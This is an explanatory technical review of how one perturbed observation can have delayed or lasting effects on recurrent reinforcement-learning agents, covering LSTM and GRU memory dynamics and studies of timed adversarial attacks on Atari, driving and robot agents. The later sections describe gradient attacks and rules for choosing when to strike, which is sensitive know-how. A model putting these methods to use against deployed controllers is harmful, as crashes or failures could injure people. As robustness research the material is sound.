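# Delayed and persistent effects of single perturbed observations on recurrent reinforcement-learning agents

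## Recurrent agents and the two ways an error can last

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game, a driving simulator or a warehouse. A recurrent agent also has a memory, a vector of numbers that it updates at every step and uses to choose its actions. Because this memory carries information from earlier observations, one false camera frame or sensor reading can influence the agent's actions long after its inputs are accurate again. A test that checks only the action taken on the false observation will not detect these later effects.

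Time runs in steps. At each step t the agent receives an observation x_t, takes an action a_t and gets a reward r_t, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has received into an action, or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one stretch of interaction from a starting state to an end, such as a finished level, a crash or a time limit. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

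R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight.

### Why an agent needs memory

An agent's observation depends on the environment's true state s_t but usually doesn't fully reveal it. Researchers call this partial observability. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of Pong, where a single screen shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and the right place for the paddle depends on the direction.

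One remedy is frame stacking. DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, took the last four screens as its input, which is enough to show velocity. In such an agent, a corrupted frame stays in the input for four decisions, after which the network computes its actions from clean frames only.

Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a common type of recurrent network) and fed it one frame per step. They made Pong harder by blanking each screen with probability one half, and the agent still played well. A single frame doesn't show the ball's velocity, so the agent had to build up that information in its memory over time.

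The general form of a recurrent agent is

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), with a_t chosen from h_t.

Here h_t is the hidden state and F is a function that the agent learned in training. An LSTM also has a cell state, c_t, while a GRU (gated recurrent unit), the other common type, has only h_t. Because h_{t-1} was itself computed from x_{t-1} and h_{t-2}, and so on back to the last memory reset, h_t depends on every observation since then. The equation sets no limit on how long an observation can affect the hidden state. How fast the effect fades depends on the trained weights and on what the agent observes next.

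Learned memory has practical limits. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a maze that tests how long an agent can remember a single bit, up to 100 steps. A recurrent agent greatly outperformed agents without memory in this maze. The paper attributes the way its performance scaled with memory length to its training, which passed error signals back through 30 steps.

### The recurrent state of the Dreamer family

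Dreamer agents learn a model of their environment and practise inside its predictions. Their memory has two parts, which Hafner and colleagues define as follows for the third generation, DreamerV3:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t)

A GRU computes the deterministic part, h_t, from the previous state and action, without using the new observation, x_t. The stochastic part, z_t, is sampled from a distribution that depends on both h_t and x_t, so each observation can correct the model's prediction.

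Suppose the observation at step 5 is false. By then h_5 is already fixed, so it is unaffected. The sample z_5 is wrong, and the action a_5 may be wrong as well. Both feed into h_6, so at step 6 the error enters the long-running part of the memory. An accurate x_6 pulls z_6 back towards the truth, but z_6 also depends on the faulty h_6, and h_7 depends on both h_6 and z_6. Observations therefore correct h only through z, one step late.

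The previous generation, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), also combines a GRU state with a random sample. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), replaces the GRU with a transformer, so the account above does not cover it.

### What the attacker may change

The attacker in this literature changes what the agent observes, not the environment itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this as an agent that acts on a false state, which the attacker picks from an allowed set around the true state, while the environment's next state still depends on the true one. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and may crash into a wall. Ordinary sensor error fits the same description, except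 that no attacker chooses the false state.

The allowed set is usually defined by a size limit. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on Dreamer-type agents, adds a perturbation δ_t to the image x_t and changes no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation budget. A second limit, on timing, also matters here and requires δ_t to be zero at all but one or a few steps.

To spend the budget well, attackers use gradients. Training a network means computing how some loss L changes with each weight. An attacker who has the weights can compute instead how L changes with each pixel. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), then moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises L:

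δ_t = ε · sign(∇L), with the gradient taken with respect to x_t.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and brings the result back within the budget after each one. The attacker's choice of L affects what kind of failure the attack finds. L can measure the change in the current action, the agent's estimate of future reward, or how far the recurrent state has moved. Maximising the change in the current action will find immediate failures, but a delayed failure may require a frame that hardly alters the current action.

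### The memory pathway and the environment pathway

A delivery robot passes a sign at a hospital gate directing laboratory parcels to the east door, and misreads "east" as "west". The route to either door is the same for the next two hundred metres, so the robot drives correctly until it reaches the fork, where it turns west. Everything it observed after the gate was accurate, and it reached the fork in the right place at the right time. The error lasted through the memory pathway, meaning that the robot's memory carried it from the gate to the fork.

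If the sign is at the fork itself, a robot that misreads it turns west at once. Even if the robot's memory loses all trace of the sign a second later, the robot is in the wrong yard and will act differently from a correctly routed robot for the next ten minutes. This is the environment pathway. A frame-stacking agent can fail this way too, so failures that outlast its stack suggest that the environment carried the error.

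The two pathways can be hard to tell apart. After the wrong turn, the robot's memory fills with accurate views of the west yard, so its hidden state differs from that of a robot that went east, even if nothing in it is false. A difference between hidden states therefore does not prove that the error persisted through the memory pathway.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, treat the environment's state and the agent's hidden state as one joint state, (s_t, h_t), which makes the bookkeeping easy. A false x_t enters at h_t. From there it can reach the next step through h_t itself, or through the action a_t, which alters s_{t+1}. There is no other way out of step t. (In a Dreamer agent the action also feeds the next hidden state directly, so a wrong action leaves a trace in both places.)

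Identifying why an error lasts matters in practice, because a memory that forgets faster would help the robot at the gate but not the one at the fork. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise separate errors of state and memory from errors that return through feedback. They warn that a collision can be blamed on an agent's predictive model when the fault lay in its safety objective or in the component that turned its plan into commands.

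### Delayed and persistent effects

An effect is delayed when the agent at first acts as it would have without the perturbation, and acts differently only at a later step, where the observation is clean. An effect is persistent when the agent keeps acting differently through many clean steps. The robot that misread the sign at the gate shows a delayed effect, and the robot at the fork shows a persistent one.

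A delay in the harm is much weaker evidence about memory than a delay in the action. The car with the GPS error may steer wrongly as soon as it receives the false reading but hit the wall several seconds later, simply because it takes that long to get there.

### Telling the pathways apart

The basic method is to run the agent twice from the same state with the same random seed, alter the observation x_t in one run, and compare the runs step by step. In a simulator, as long as the two runs have taken identical actions, the environment is in the same state in both and every observation except x_t is identical, so only the agent's hidden state can differ. If the actions first differ several steps after x_t, the hidden state carried the error to that point.

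After that first different action, the error can persist through both pathways. The inference works cleanly only when actions are discrete, like the buttons of a game controller. With continuous actions, such as joint torques, the altered frame will nearly always change the current action slightly, and the environment may amplify the difference.

The next tool is swapping hidden states, a form of activation patching, in which researchers save internal values from one run of a network and write them into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. Putting clean values into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the clean values were necessary to maintain it. The two tests are not equivalent, so an experimenter should run both.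 For a recurrent agent, the outcomes can be interpreted as follows.

| Clean memory in the perturbed run's situation | Perturbed memory in the clean run's situation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recovers | Agent fails | Memory carries the failure |
| Agent still fails | Agent does well | The situation carries it |
| Agent still fails | Agent fails | Either one is enough |
| Agent recovers | Agent does well | The failure needs both together |

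An experimenter who ran only the first test would confuse the second row with the third and conclude that memory was harmless, even though it could have caused the failure by itself.

Once the runs have drifted apart, swapping in the "clean" hidden state could cause a new error, because that state no longer matches the perturbed agent's situation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, lists a related danger, that patching can create hidden states the network would not normally reach. Swapping right after the altered frame is safer, as is recomputing the hidden state from the perturbed run's own observations with only the false one corrected. Writing a run's own hidden state back into it, and checking that nothing changes, is a useful control.

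In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested two robot policies on a task in which the robot must return a block to the tray it came from. They held the current input fixed and replaced the stored history. With its own history rebuilt, one policy succeeded in 48 of 48 continuations and the other in 47. With a history that pointed to the opposite tray, neither policy succeeded, and all 48 continuations of each went for the tray in the inserted memory. When they swapped the history early in one policy's run, the robot's next movements favoured neither tray, but all 24 continuations with each history later committed to the tray that the history indicated, so memory had a delayed effect on the robot's actions. However, these policies store past observations in a bank, and the experiment replaced the whole history, so the results do not show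 whether one altered frame could have as large an effect on an LSTM or a GRU.

The same experiments suggest how the two pathways combine over time. On another task, the researchers erased one policy's memory and rebuilt it from the recorded history at the very next decision, which recovered all 12 successes lost to the erasure. In a separate set of 36 episodes, they let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands before the repair. The robot then succeeded in 20 episodes, compared with 6 without the repair and 26 when its memory was never erased. Four of the 36 episodes never reached the point of repair. The rest of the shortfall is plausibly due to what the robot did before the repair, which correcting its memory could not undo.

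Other systems show the same dependence on stored state. In *MemJev*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a robot controller that combines a window of eight recent frames with a fixed-size recurrent state (neither an LSTM nor a GRU). When they replaced that state before every decision with one from another episode, success fell from 57.3 to 36.6 percent, even though the recent frames stayed accurate. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) applies the paired design to coding agents that keep notes in files. Swapping in notes from a different task, with the task state held fixed, lowered success by 11.5 percentage points.

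How long such an error lasts depends partly on whether later observations can correct it. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports tests in which an agent's memory summary was replaced once with one from another task. In a game about finding keys, the agent headed for the other task's key, and the damage persisted even after the summary was rewritten. In a card-counting game, the agent answered with the other task's counts until the next rewrite, which moved its answers partly back towards the correct counts. The early cards never reappeared, so the agent could learn that its counts were wrong only from its rewards.

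For some agents, a version of the swap happens naturally between episodes. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) examines LSTM agents that keep h_t and c_t when an episode ends and the environment resets. If altering a frame in one episode changes behaviour in the next, and the next episode starts from the same state as it would have without the alteration, only memory can have carried the error over.

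All of these comparisons require controlling randomness, which is hard to do outside a simulator. When Zhang and colleagues moved their test to a physical two-armed robot, repeated runs that began with identical commands diverged. Changing the random seed moved the robot's joints by 0.0674 radians on average, about nine times as much as swapping its memory did.

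## How long a disturbance stays in an LSTM or GRU

After a false observation enters an agent's memory, the equations that update the memory determine how quickly its effect fades. LSTMs and GRUs both control this with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step and multiplies by its stored values. A gate near 1 lets a value through almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 blocks it.

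### The LSTM equations

In notation close to that of Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, an LSTM computes six things at each step:

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), the forget gate

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), the input gate

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o), the output gate

c̃_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c), the candidate

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t, the cell state

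h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), the hidden state

Training sets the matrices W and U and the biases b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, so each memory unit has its own gates.

The candidate is new content that the network could store. The input gate sets how much of it enters the cell, and the forget gate sets how much of the old cell value stays. The output gate sets how much of the cell value passes into the hidden state. The agent uses the hidden state to choose its action, and the network uses it to compute its next gates.

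A cell can therefore hold a value for many steps while its output gate is closed, without affecting the agent's actions, until a later observation opens the gate. This is one way the delivery robot could carry "west" for two hundred metres while still driving well.

### The GRU equations

A GRU has two gates and no separate cell:

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z), the update gate

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r), the reset gate

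h̃_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + b_h), the candidate

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t, the hidden state

The update gate sets the share of the old state that the candidate replaces. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into computing the candidate. (This z_t is unrelated to Dreamer's random sample, which happens to share the letter, and some papers swap the roles of z_t and 1 − z_t.)

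A GRU uses one gate to control both how much of a unit's old value it discards and how much new content it writes, so it cannot write much without discarding as much. An LSTM can, because its forget and input gates have separate weights and biases, a difference that *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) also notes.

### The direct path

Take two runs of an LSTM that differ only in the observation x_t, and let δc_t be the gap between their cell states just afterwards. Suppose for now that the gates and candidates are the same in both runs from then on. Subtracting one run's update from the other's cancels the new content and leaves

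δc_{t+1} = f_{t+1} ⊙ δc_t

and so, after k clean steps,

δc_{t+k} = f_{t+k} ⊙ … ⊙ f_{t+2} ⊙ f_{t+1} ⊙ δc_t.

Each step multiplies the disturbance by the forget gate in an LSTM and by (1 − z) in a GRU, where z is the update gate. If this factor has a constant value a, the half-life of the disturbance is ln 0.5 / ln a steps.

| Share kept at each step | Half-life in steps | Steps until 1 percent is left |
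|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

When a gate is close to 1, a small change in its value greatly changes the half-life of a disturbance. An increase from 0.99 to 0.999 is barely visible on a plot of gate values, but it multiplies the half-life by about ten.

Real gates vary from step to step, and because their values multiply, a single small one can remove most of a disturbance. If the forget gate stays at 0.99 for 100 steps, 37 percent of the disturbance remains. If it falls to 0.01 at one of those steps, 0.4 percent remains. One clean observation can therefore clear an error that would otherwise last for hundreds of steps, if the network has learned to close its forget gate on observations of that kind.

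Tallec and Ollivier derive the same connection between gates and memory by considering data that arrive at different speeds. If a network's data arrive ten times more slowly, it must update its state ten times more slowly to behave in the same way. An ordinary recurrent network cannot do this, but a network that multiplies each update by a factor g and keeps 1 − g of its old state can. The resulting equation is much like the GRU's hidden-state equation, and the network retains information for roughly 1/g steps. To remember for about T steps, an LSTM therefore needs forget gates near 1 − 1/T and input gates near 1/T. After T steps, such a cell still holds about 37 percent of a disturbance.

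Engineers influence these values before training through the forget gate's initial bias. A common choice is 1 or 2, which puts the gate near 0.73 or 0.88 and the half-life at 2.2 or 5.5 steps. Tallec and Ollivier's chrono initialization instead draws the biases so that the units' memories spread over a range up to a chosen T. With T at 1,000, the slowest units start with forget gates near 0.999. Chrono initialization heavily outperformed the standard choice when networks had to reproduce a sequence after delays of 500 and 2,000 steps. A network with such a long memory could also retain a perturbed observation for 2,000 steps.

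### What the direct path leaves out

The derivation above assumed identical gates in both runs. That assumption fails as soon as the disturbance shows in the hidden state, because every gate and candidate depends on h_{t-1}. For a small disturbance in an LSTM, the fuller account is

δc_{t+1} ≈ f_{t+1} ⊙ δc_t + G_{t+1} δh_t

where the matrix G collects the effects of the disturbed hidden state on the next forget gate, input gate and candidate. A disturbance in one unit can spread to others this way.

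Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, write out the full derivative for both networks. In the notation used here, the GRU's is

∂h_t/∂h_{t-1} = D(1 − z_t) + D(z_t) D(1 − h̃_t²) U_h [D(r_t) + D(h_{t-1}) D(r′_t) U_r] + D(h̃_t − h_{t-1}) D(z′_t) U_z

where D(v) is a diagonal matrix with the entries of v, and z′ = z(1 − z) is the slope of the gate (likewise for r′). The first term is the direct path. The second is the effect on the candidate, both straight from the old state and by way of the reset gate. The third is the effect on the update gate, which is greatest when the gate is half open and the candidate is far from the stored value.

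These extra terms can outweigh the first one. Can and colleagues studied large, untrained networks with random weights and constant inputs. In such a GRU with zero biases and its state at rest, every update gate equals 0.5, so the direct path halves a disturbance at each step. With the extra terms included, the slowest-fading pattern of disturbance changes by a factor of 0.5 + 0.25a per step, where a measures the spread of the weights in U_h. At a = 1 the factor is 0.75, so the disturbance fades more slowly than it would through the direct path alone. At a = 3 the factor is 1.25, so a small disturbance grows by a quarter at each step.

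In their analysis, the forget and update gates mainly determine how many patterns of disturbance fade slowly, while the LSTM's input and output gates and the GRU's reset gate have more influence on whether any pattern grows. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that in LSTMs with chrono initialization and an output-gate bias of zero, the resting state becomes unstable once the gain (the overall scale of the recurrent weights) exceeds 2, whatever range of memory times the engineer chose. So a long memory does not by itself make a network unstable, at least at the start of training.

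*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work by Ohno and Kumagai, who found that the forget gate still plays a dominant role in the LSTM's timescale under more general conditions than these idealised cases.

### Three kinds of damage

One false observation can harm the memory in three ways, and they differ in what it takes to recover.

A perturbed observation can write a false entry into a cell if the input gate opens while the candidate holds the wrong content, as when the robot stores "west". The error then fades at the rates just described, like anything else in that cell, unless the network overwrites it sooner.

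A disturbance can also erase a true entry. Suppose the robot read the sign correctly, but ten seconds later a flash of sunlight on the camera drives the relevant forget gate to zero. The robot loses the instruction without storing anything false in its place. A closed input gate does similar damage if it blocks a true entry during the only moment the sign is in view. The loss matters for as long as an undisturbed agent would have kept the information, and clean observations repair it only if they contain that information again. In a GRU, erasing and writing usually happen together, because an update gate near 1 replaces the old value with the candidate.

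Third, it can push the state into another basin of attraction. A basin is the set of states from which a system settles into the same long-run behaviour, and a network with two basins can store one bit by being in one or the other. A GRU with a single unit is enough to show this. Let its reset gate be 1, its update gate 0.1 and its candidate tanh(2h) whenever the observation is clean. Then

h_{t+1} = 0.9 h_t + 0.1 tanh(2h_t).

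This unit settles at about 0.96 from any starting state above zero and at about −0.96 from any below. Suppose it is at 0.96 when a false observation raises the update gate to 0.95 and drives the candidate to nearly −1. The state moves to about −0.90 in one step, then settles at −0.96 and stays there however many clean steps of this kind follow. The half-life calculated from the direct path alone would be 6.6 steps.

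### Bounded and accumulating memory

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate between −1 and 1. If the state starts in that range, as it does when an episode begins with a state of zeros, it stays in that range, so two runs can't differ by more than 2 in any unit, however long the disturbance persists.

The LSTM's cell has no such fixed limit because its forget and input gates can both be near 1, which lets each step add to the total. With a constant forget gate of 0.99, a cell can build up to a value of 100. A single observation can write at most 1 into a cell, but it can erase everything the cell has accumulated.

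An error in a large cell value can also leave the hidden state almost unchanged, because the hidden state contains tanh(c_t), which is nearly flat for large c_t. For example, an agent might use a cell as a timer that starts at 10, drops by 1 per step and triggers an action at zero. If a false observation sets the forget gate to 0.5 for one step, the cell falls from 10 to 5. Both tanh(10) and tanh(5) exceed 0.9999, so the hidden state, the gates and the action barely change. Five steps later, the disturbed timer reaches zero while the clean one is still at 5, so the agent acts too early. Comparing only the hidden states of the two runs would show almost no difference for the first few steps, so experimenters have to compare the cell states as well.

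### Contraction and the Lyapunov exponent

Some networks forget every disturbance, whatever its size. A network is contracting if there is a number ρ below 1 such that, for any two memory states h and h′ and any observation x,

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ ρ ‖h − h′‖.

Here F is the update rule, and for an LSTM h stands for the hidden and cell states together. After two runs receive the same observations for k steps, the gap between their states is at most ρ^k times its size at the start of those steps. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), a tutorial, distinguishes contraction from having a bounded state. A standard recurrent network with bounded units can still be chaotic, which contraction rules out.

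*Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) gives conditions on an LSTM's weights that guarantee stability, and a way to enforce them during training. Its stable models often performed about as well as unstable ones. But the paper also proves that a feed-forward network, which has no memory, can approximate a stable recurrent one. This is possible because a stable network's output depends almost entirely on a window of recent observations. With ρ = 0.9, the trace of an observation falls below 0.003 percent of its original size after 100 steps. At that rate, an agent would lose a bit it needed from 1,000 steps earlier. The one-unit GRU above can hold its bit indefinitely because it is not contracting.

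Limiting only some of a GRU's recurrent weights gives partial protection against a disturbance. In *Lightweight Gated Recurrent Unit Variants for Real-Time Channel Prediction*, Christodoulides, Deliparaschos and colleagues (2026) trained GRUs to predict the state of a radio channel, with and without a limit on the size of the recurrent weights that feed the candidate. In paired runs, they temporarily corrupted the observations and then let each network continue on its own predictions. The limit reduced the average deviation of the hidden state by about 15 percent and the peak by 13 percent, although the unconstrained GRU made more accurate predictions. Their guarantee covers only the candidate, so the update gate and the direct path can still carry a disturbance forward. The networks also didn't control anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent would act.

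When a guarantee is out of reach, researchers can measure how fast nearby runs converge. If δ_t is the size of the gap between two runs at step t, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent over k steps is

λ = (1/k) ln(δ_{t+k} / δ_t).

The exponent is negative if the runs have moved closer together and positive if they have separated. At λ = −0.05, each step leaves about 95 percent of the gap between the runs. The gap halves in about 14 steps and shrinks to a tenth in about 46, since e^(−0.05 × 46) ≈ 0.1.

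### Small disturbances and large ones

Experimenters normally compute the exponent from a tiny disturbance, so it describes the neighbourhood of one run and doesn't measure the distance to the edge of the basin.

When the one-unit GRU is near its resting value of 0.96, each step multiplies a small disturbance by about 0.917, which gives an exponent of −0.087. A disturbance of 0.01 shrinks tenfold in 26 steps. The unit is therefore stable against disturbances of that size, but the exponent doesn't show what larger ones do. A false observation that pushes the state to −0.04 moves it permanently to the other resting value. One that pushes it only to 0.04 leaves it in the original basin, but the state still takes about 30 steps to climb back to 0.5, because the pull towards either resting value is weak near the border between the basins.

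Can and colleagues found the same combination in large random GRUs. When the weight size a is roughly between 1.4 and 2 and the weights into the reset gate are strong enough, a stable resting state coexists with chaotic activity. A small disturbance then dies away, while a larger one can set off activity that never settles. They did not study trained networks in this way, so their results don't show how often training produces this combination.

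A network may also have a continuous line of resting states. This case is between fading and switching, because a disturbance along the line neither grows nor shrinks. Can and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which trained gated networks tended towards such lines. The lines are well suited to storing a quantity such as a position or a running total, because the network stays where an observation moves it. For the same reason, a shift in the stored quantity caused by a false observation can persist.

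Li and colleagues measured negative exponents in trained GRU policies, but they used tiny disturbances, so the exponents do not show what a larger disturbance would do. A better test for single false observations would start from the displacement such an observation actually causes and follow the run long enough to see whether that displacement shrinks to zero or levels off.

### Memory timescales in trained networks

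Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, compared paired runs of a trained LSTM that predicts the next word of a text. They gave the network the second half of 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each preceded either by its real first half or by one of 30 random passages. Both runs received the same words in the second half, so any remaining difference came from memory of what came before.

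In a word-by-word LSTM, the difference between runs halved in under 3 words for about 70 percent of the 635 units that the researchers could measure. About 13 percent took more than 7 words, and some of the slower units still differed considerably after 20. A second LSTM, which worked character by character, showed a similar pattern, and its slowest unit took 50 characters. Long-timescale units were also rare in a GRU, though the researchers call that analysis preliminary.

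A single half-life for the whole network would hide this spread. A disturbance could seem to vanish within a few steps because most units have recovered, while a small group still carries it. In the LSTMs, units with longer timescales also tended to have more strong connections to other units' gates, so the remaining disturbance may have more influence than its size suggests.

When a full stop separated the two passages, most units had a timescale near zero, apparently because the network had learned to clear its memory at the end of a sentence. An agent might similarly learn to clear its memory when it enters a new room or starts a new task, in which case an error would persist until the next such event. However, these experiments replaced a whole passage, which is a far larger disturbance than one false word.

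*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on timescale for an agent that acts. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train LSTM agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents sensed only their own movement, yet reached the goal in 95 percent of episodes in new houses. To find out how much history the agents used, the researchers rebuilt the memory at every step from only the last k observations, starting from a blank state. With k = 1, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

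Part of that loss could come from starting an LSTM with a blank memory in the middle of an episode, which never happened in training. As a check, agents were trained specifically for limited memories. Even at 256 steps, the longest memory that could be trained, these agents did not match one with unlimited memory. So trained LSTM agents use information hundreds of steps old.

The test removed every old observation at once, so it still doesn't measure how long one false reading would last. Losing a single observation might make no difference when hundreds of others carry overlapping information. The researchers also copied a finished agent's memory into a second agent, which then navigated the same route much better than it could without the copy and skipped the detours the first had made. They interpret the missing detours as forgetting, with the memory retaining mainly what matters for reaching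 the goal. If so, an error about a dead end might fade quickly while an error about the layout of the house persists.

### One altered frame in a trained agent

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct measurement in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. They trained agents on ten simple games with seven kinds of memory, including a GRU but not an LSTM. They recorded episodes, added noise to one frame of each recording and computed how the agent's later outputs changed. The later frames in a recording are fixed, so the noise could not affect those outputs by changing the agent's actions and therefore what it observed next.

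Their most specific result comes from an agent with a linear recurrent unit (LRU) playing a pole-balancing game. One noisy frame could still alter the agent's estimates of future reward 50 and 100 steps later, by enough to change which action it preferred. The change in preference matters because a lingering difference in the estimates would be harmless if it never affected the agent's choices.

An LRU has no gates, though, so its memory fades at rates fixed during training, regardless of what the agent observes. A GRU or an LSTM can clear an error by closing a gate on a later frame. The figures of 50 and 100 steps therefore do not carry over to these networks, which might forget the error sooner or, if they have a second basin of attraction, never.

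Wang and colleagues also tested a GRU agent trained with a different method, PPO. A noisy frame early in the episode changed the probabilities that the agent later assigned to its actions. This is direct evidence that one altered observation can affect a GRU agent's later decisions through memory alone. They do not state in their text how much later the effect appeared, and they do not report how often it would lead to a different action or how much it would reduce the agent's reward.

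The noise in these tests was unlike anything in training, and the experiments did not impose the small per-pixel limits usual in adversarial attacks. The noise was also random, not designed to cause a delayed error. To rule out the possibility that the strange images had disrupted the part of the network that processes pictures, the researchers also ran a version in which they shuffled the first few frames of an episode. The agents' later outputs still changed, even though each image was ordinary and only the order was wrong. Those examples used an LRU and a transformer, and altered several frames instead of one.

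Another analysis in the paper suggests why an irrelevant frame can matter at all. It measured how sensitive the agent's estimate of future reward at the end of a stretch of play was to each frame, as a share of the total sensitivity. It used versions of the games in which the current frame shows everything, so an ideal agent's estimate would depend only on that frame. Frames from the first two-thirds of the episode still had a substantial share, for every kind of memory and every game, even though the agents had a connection that bypassed memory. Agents evidently store information they do not need, and they can store a false frame along with it. Because the analysis measured shares rather than absolute sizes, it does not show how fast a disturbance decays.

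No published study appears to have measured how the distance between memory states, or the loss of return, changes with the delay after one false observation in an LSTM or GRU agent. The replay method could measure the first with little extra work. An experimenter would alter one frame of a recording, store h_t (and c_t for an LSTM) at every later step, and plot the distance between memory states beside the product of the forget gates, or of 1 − z, from the same run. If the two curves fell together, the direct path would account for most of the persistence. If the distance levelled off well above zero while the product kept falling, a basin change would be more likely. Measuring lost return requires letting the agent act on its disturbed memory, so the environment pathway could also contribute to the result.

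## Attacks on a few chosen frames in Atari, driving and robot simulators

The attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) altered every frame an Atari agent received. Attacks on every frame are easier to detect, so researchers began to alter fewer. By 2020, they could make a simulated racing car crash by altering a single observation at a well-chosen moment. Most of the agents they attacked had no recurrent memory, however, so these experiments mainly show how an error's effects persist through the environment.

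### Spaced and value-guided attacks in Pong

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked a Pong agent they had trained with A3C, a method in which the network outputs action probabilities and a value estimate, its prediction of future reward. They used FGSM with ε = 0.001 to push the agent away from its preferred action and varied which frames they altered.

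Altering every tenth frame, about 125 frames per game, had little effect. Altering only the frames on which the value estimate exceeded 1.4, about 120 per game, was very effective. Kos and Song reasoned that an error harms the agent most when it is close to winning a point.

Another version of the attack computed a new perturbation only at every tenth frame and added it to the next nine frames as well. This did as much damage as computing a new perturbation for every frame. It saves the attacker computation, but it leaves the agent no clean frames in which to recover.

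### Whether the Pong agent had an LSTM

Kos and Song do not mention an LSTM, but their description suggests that the agent had one. At each step it received a single grey image of 42 by 42 pixels, which doesn't show which way the ball is moving, and it still learned to play optimally. They used a TensorFlow implementation of A3C but did not name it. OpenAI's *universe starter agent* (2016) was a public implementation of this kind, with instructions for Pong. Its file *envs.py* crops each screen and shrinks it to one grey image of the same size, and its policy is an LSTM with 256 units. Kos and Song may have used it, but the evidence is circumstantial.

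If the agent did have an LSTM, the every-tenth-frame attack could have failed even if the memory had not recovered within nine clean frames. Suppose the memory keeps a fraction a of any disturbance at each step, and every altered frame pushes it in the same direction. Altering every frame then builds up a disturbance 1/(1 − a) times as large as a single frame causes, while altering every tenth frame multiplies it by at most 1/(1 − a¹⁰). With a = 0.99, these factors are 100 and about 10. With a = 0.5, they are 2 and about 1. The spaced attack would be weaker against both networks, although a disturbance fades very slowly in the first and almost at once in the second.

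The result is evidence that single altered frames don't often cause lasting damage. If one in 50 of the altered frames had put the memory into a state from which the agent could not recover, about 92 percent of games would have gone wrong at some point. But Kos and Song used small perturbations aimed at the current action, and a frame designed to corrupt the memory might have done more damage.

The value-guided attack is also hard to interpret. Value estimates usually change gradually, so the altered frames probably came in clusters, which would have given a recurrent memory little time to recover. But an agent can also miss the ball because it misplaced its paddle for several frames in a row, even if its memory is unaffected. It would help to test an agent known to be recurrent, as Zhang and colleagues do in *ARB4WM*, which includes every-nth-frame attacks on Dreamer-type agents.

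### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, posed the choice of moments as an optimization problem. The attacker may alter only a small number of an episode's L steps and wants to lower the return as much as possible. There are 2^L ways to choose the steps, far too many to search, so they used a simple rule based on the agent's current preferences:

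c(x_t) = max_a π(a | x_t) − min_a π(a | x_t)

Here π(a | x_t) is the probability that the agent gives to action a. The attacker alters x_t whenever c reaches a threshold β, so a lower threshold means more attacks. DQN agents give actions scores instead of probabilities, so the researchers first converted the scores into probabilities.

In Pong, c is small while the ball is far from the paddle, because no move is much better than another, and rises when the agent has to move at once. In the paper's illustration, altering the observation at step 25 did no harm, but altering it at step 84, just as the paddle needed to go up, made the agent go down and miss the ball.

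At the chosen moments, the attacker used a gradient method stronger than FGSM to make the agent take its least preferred action. In five Atari games, altering an average of 25 percent of the steps lowered the score as much as altering all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

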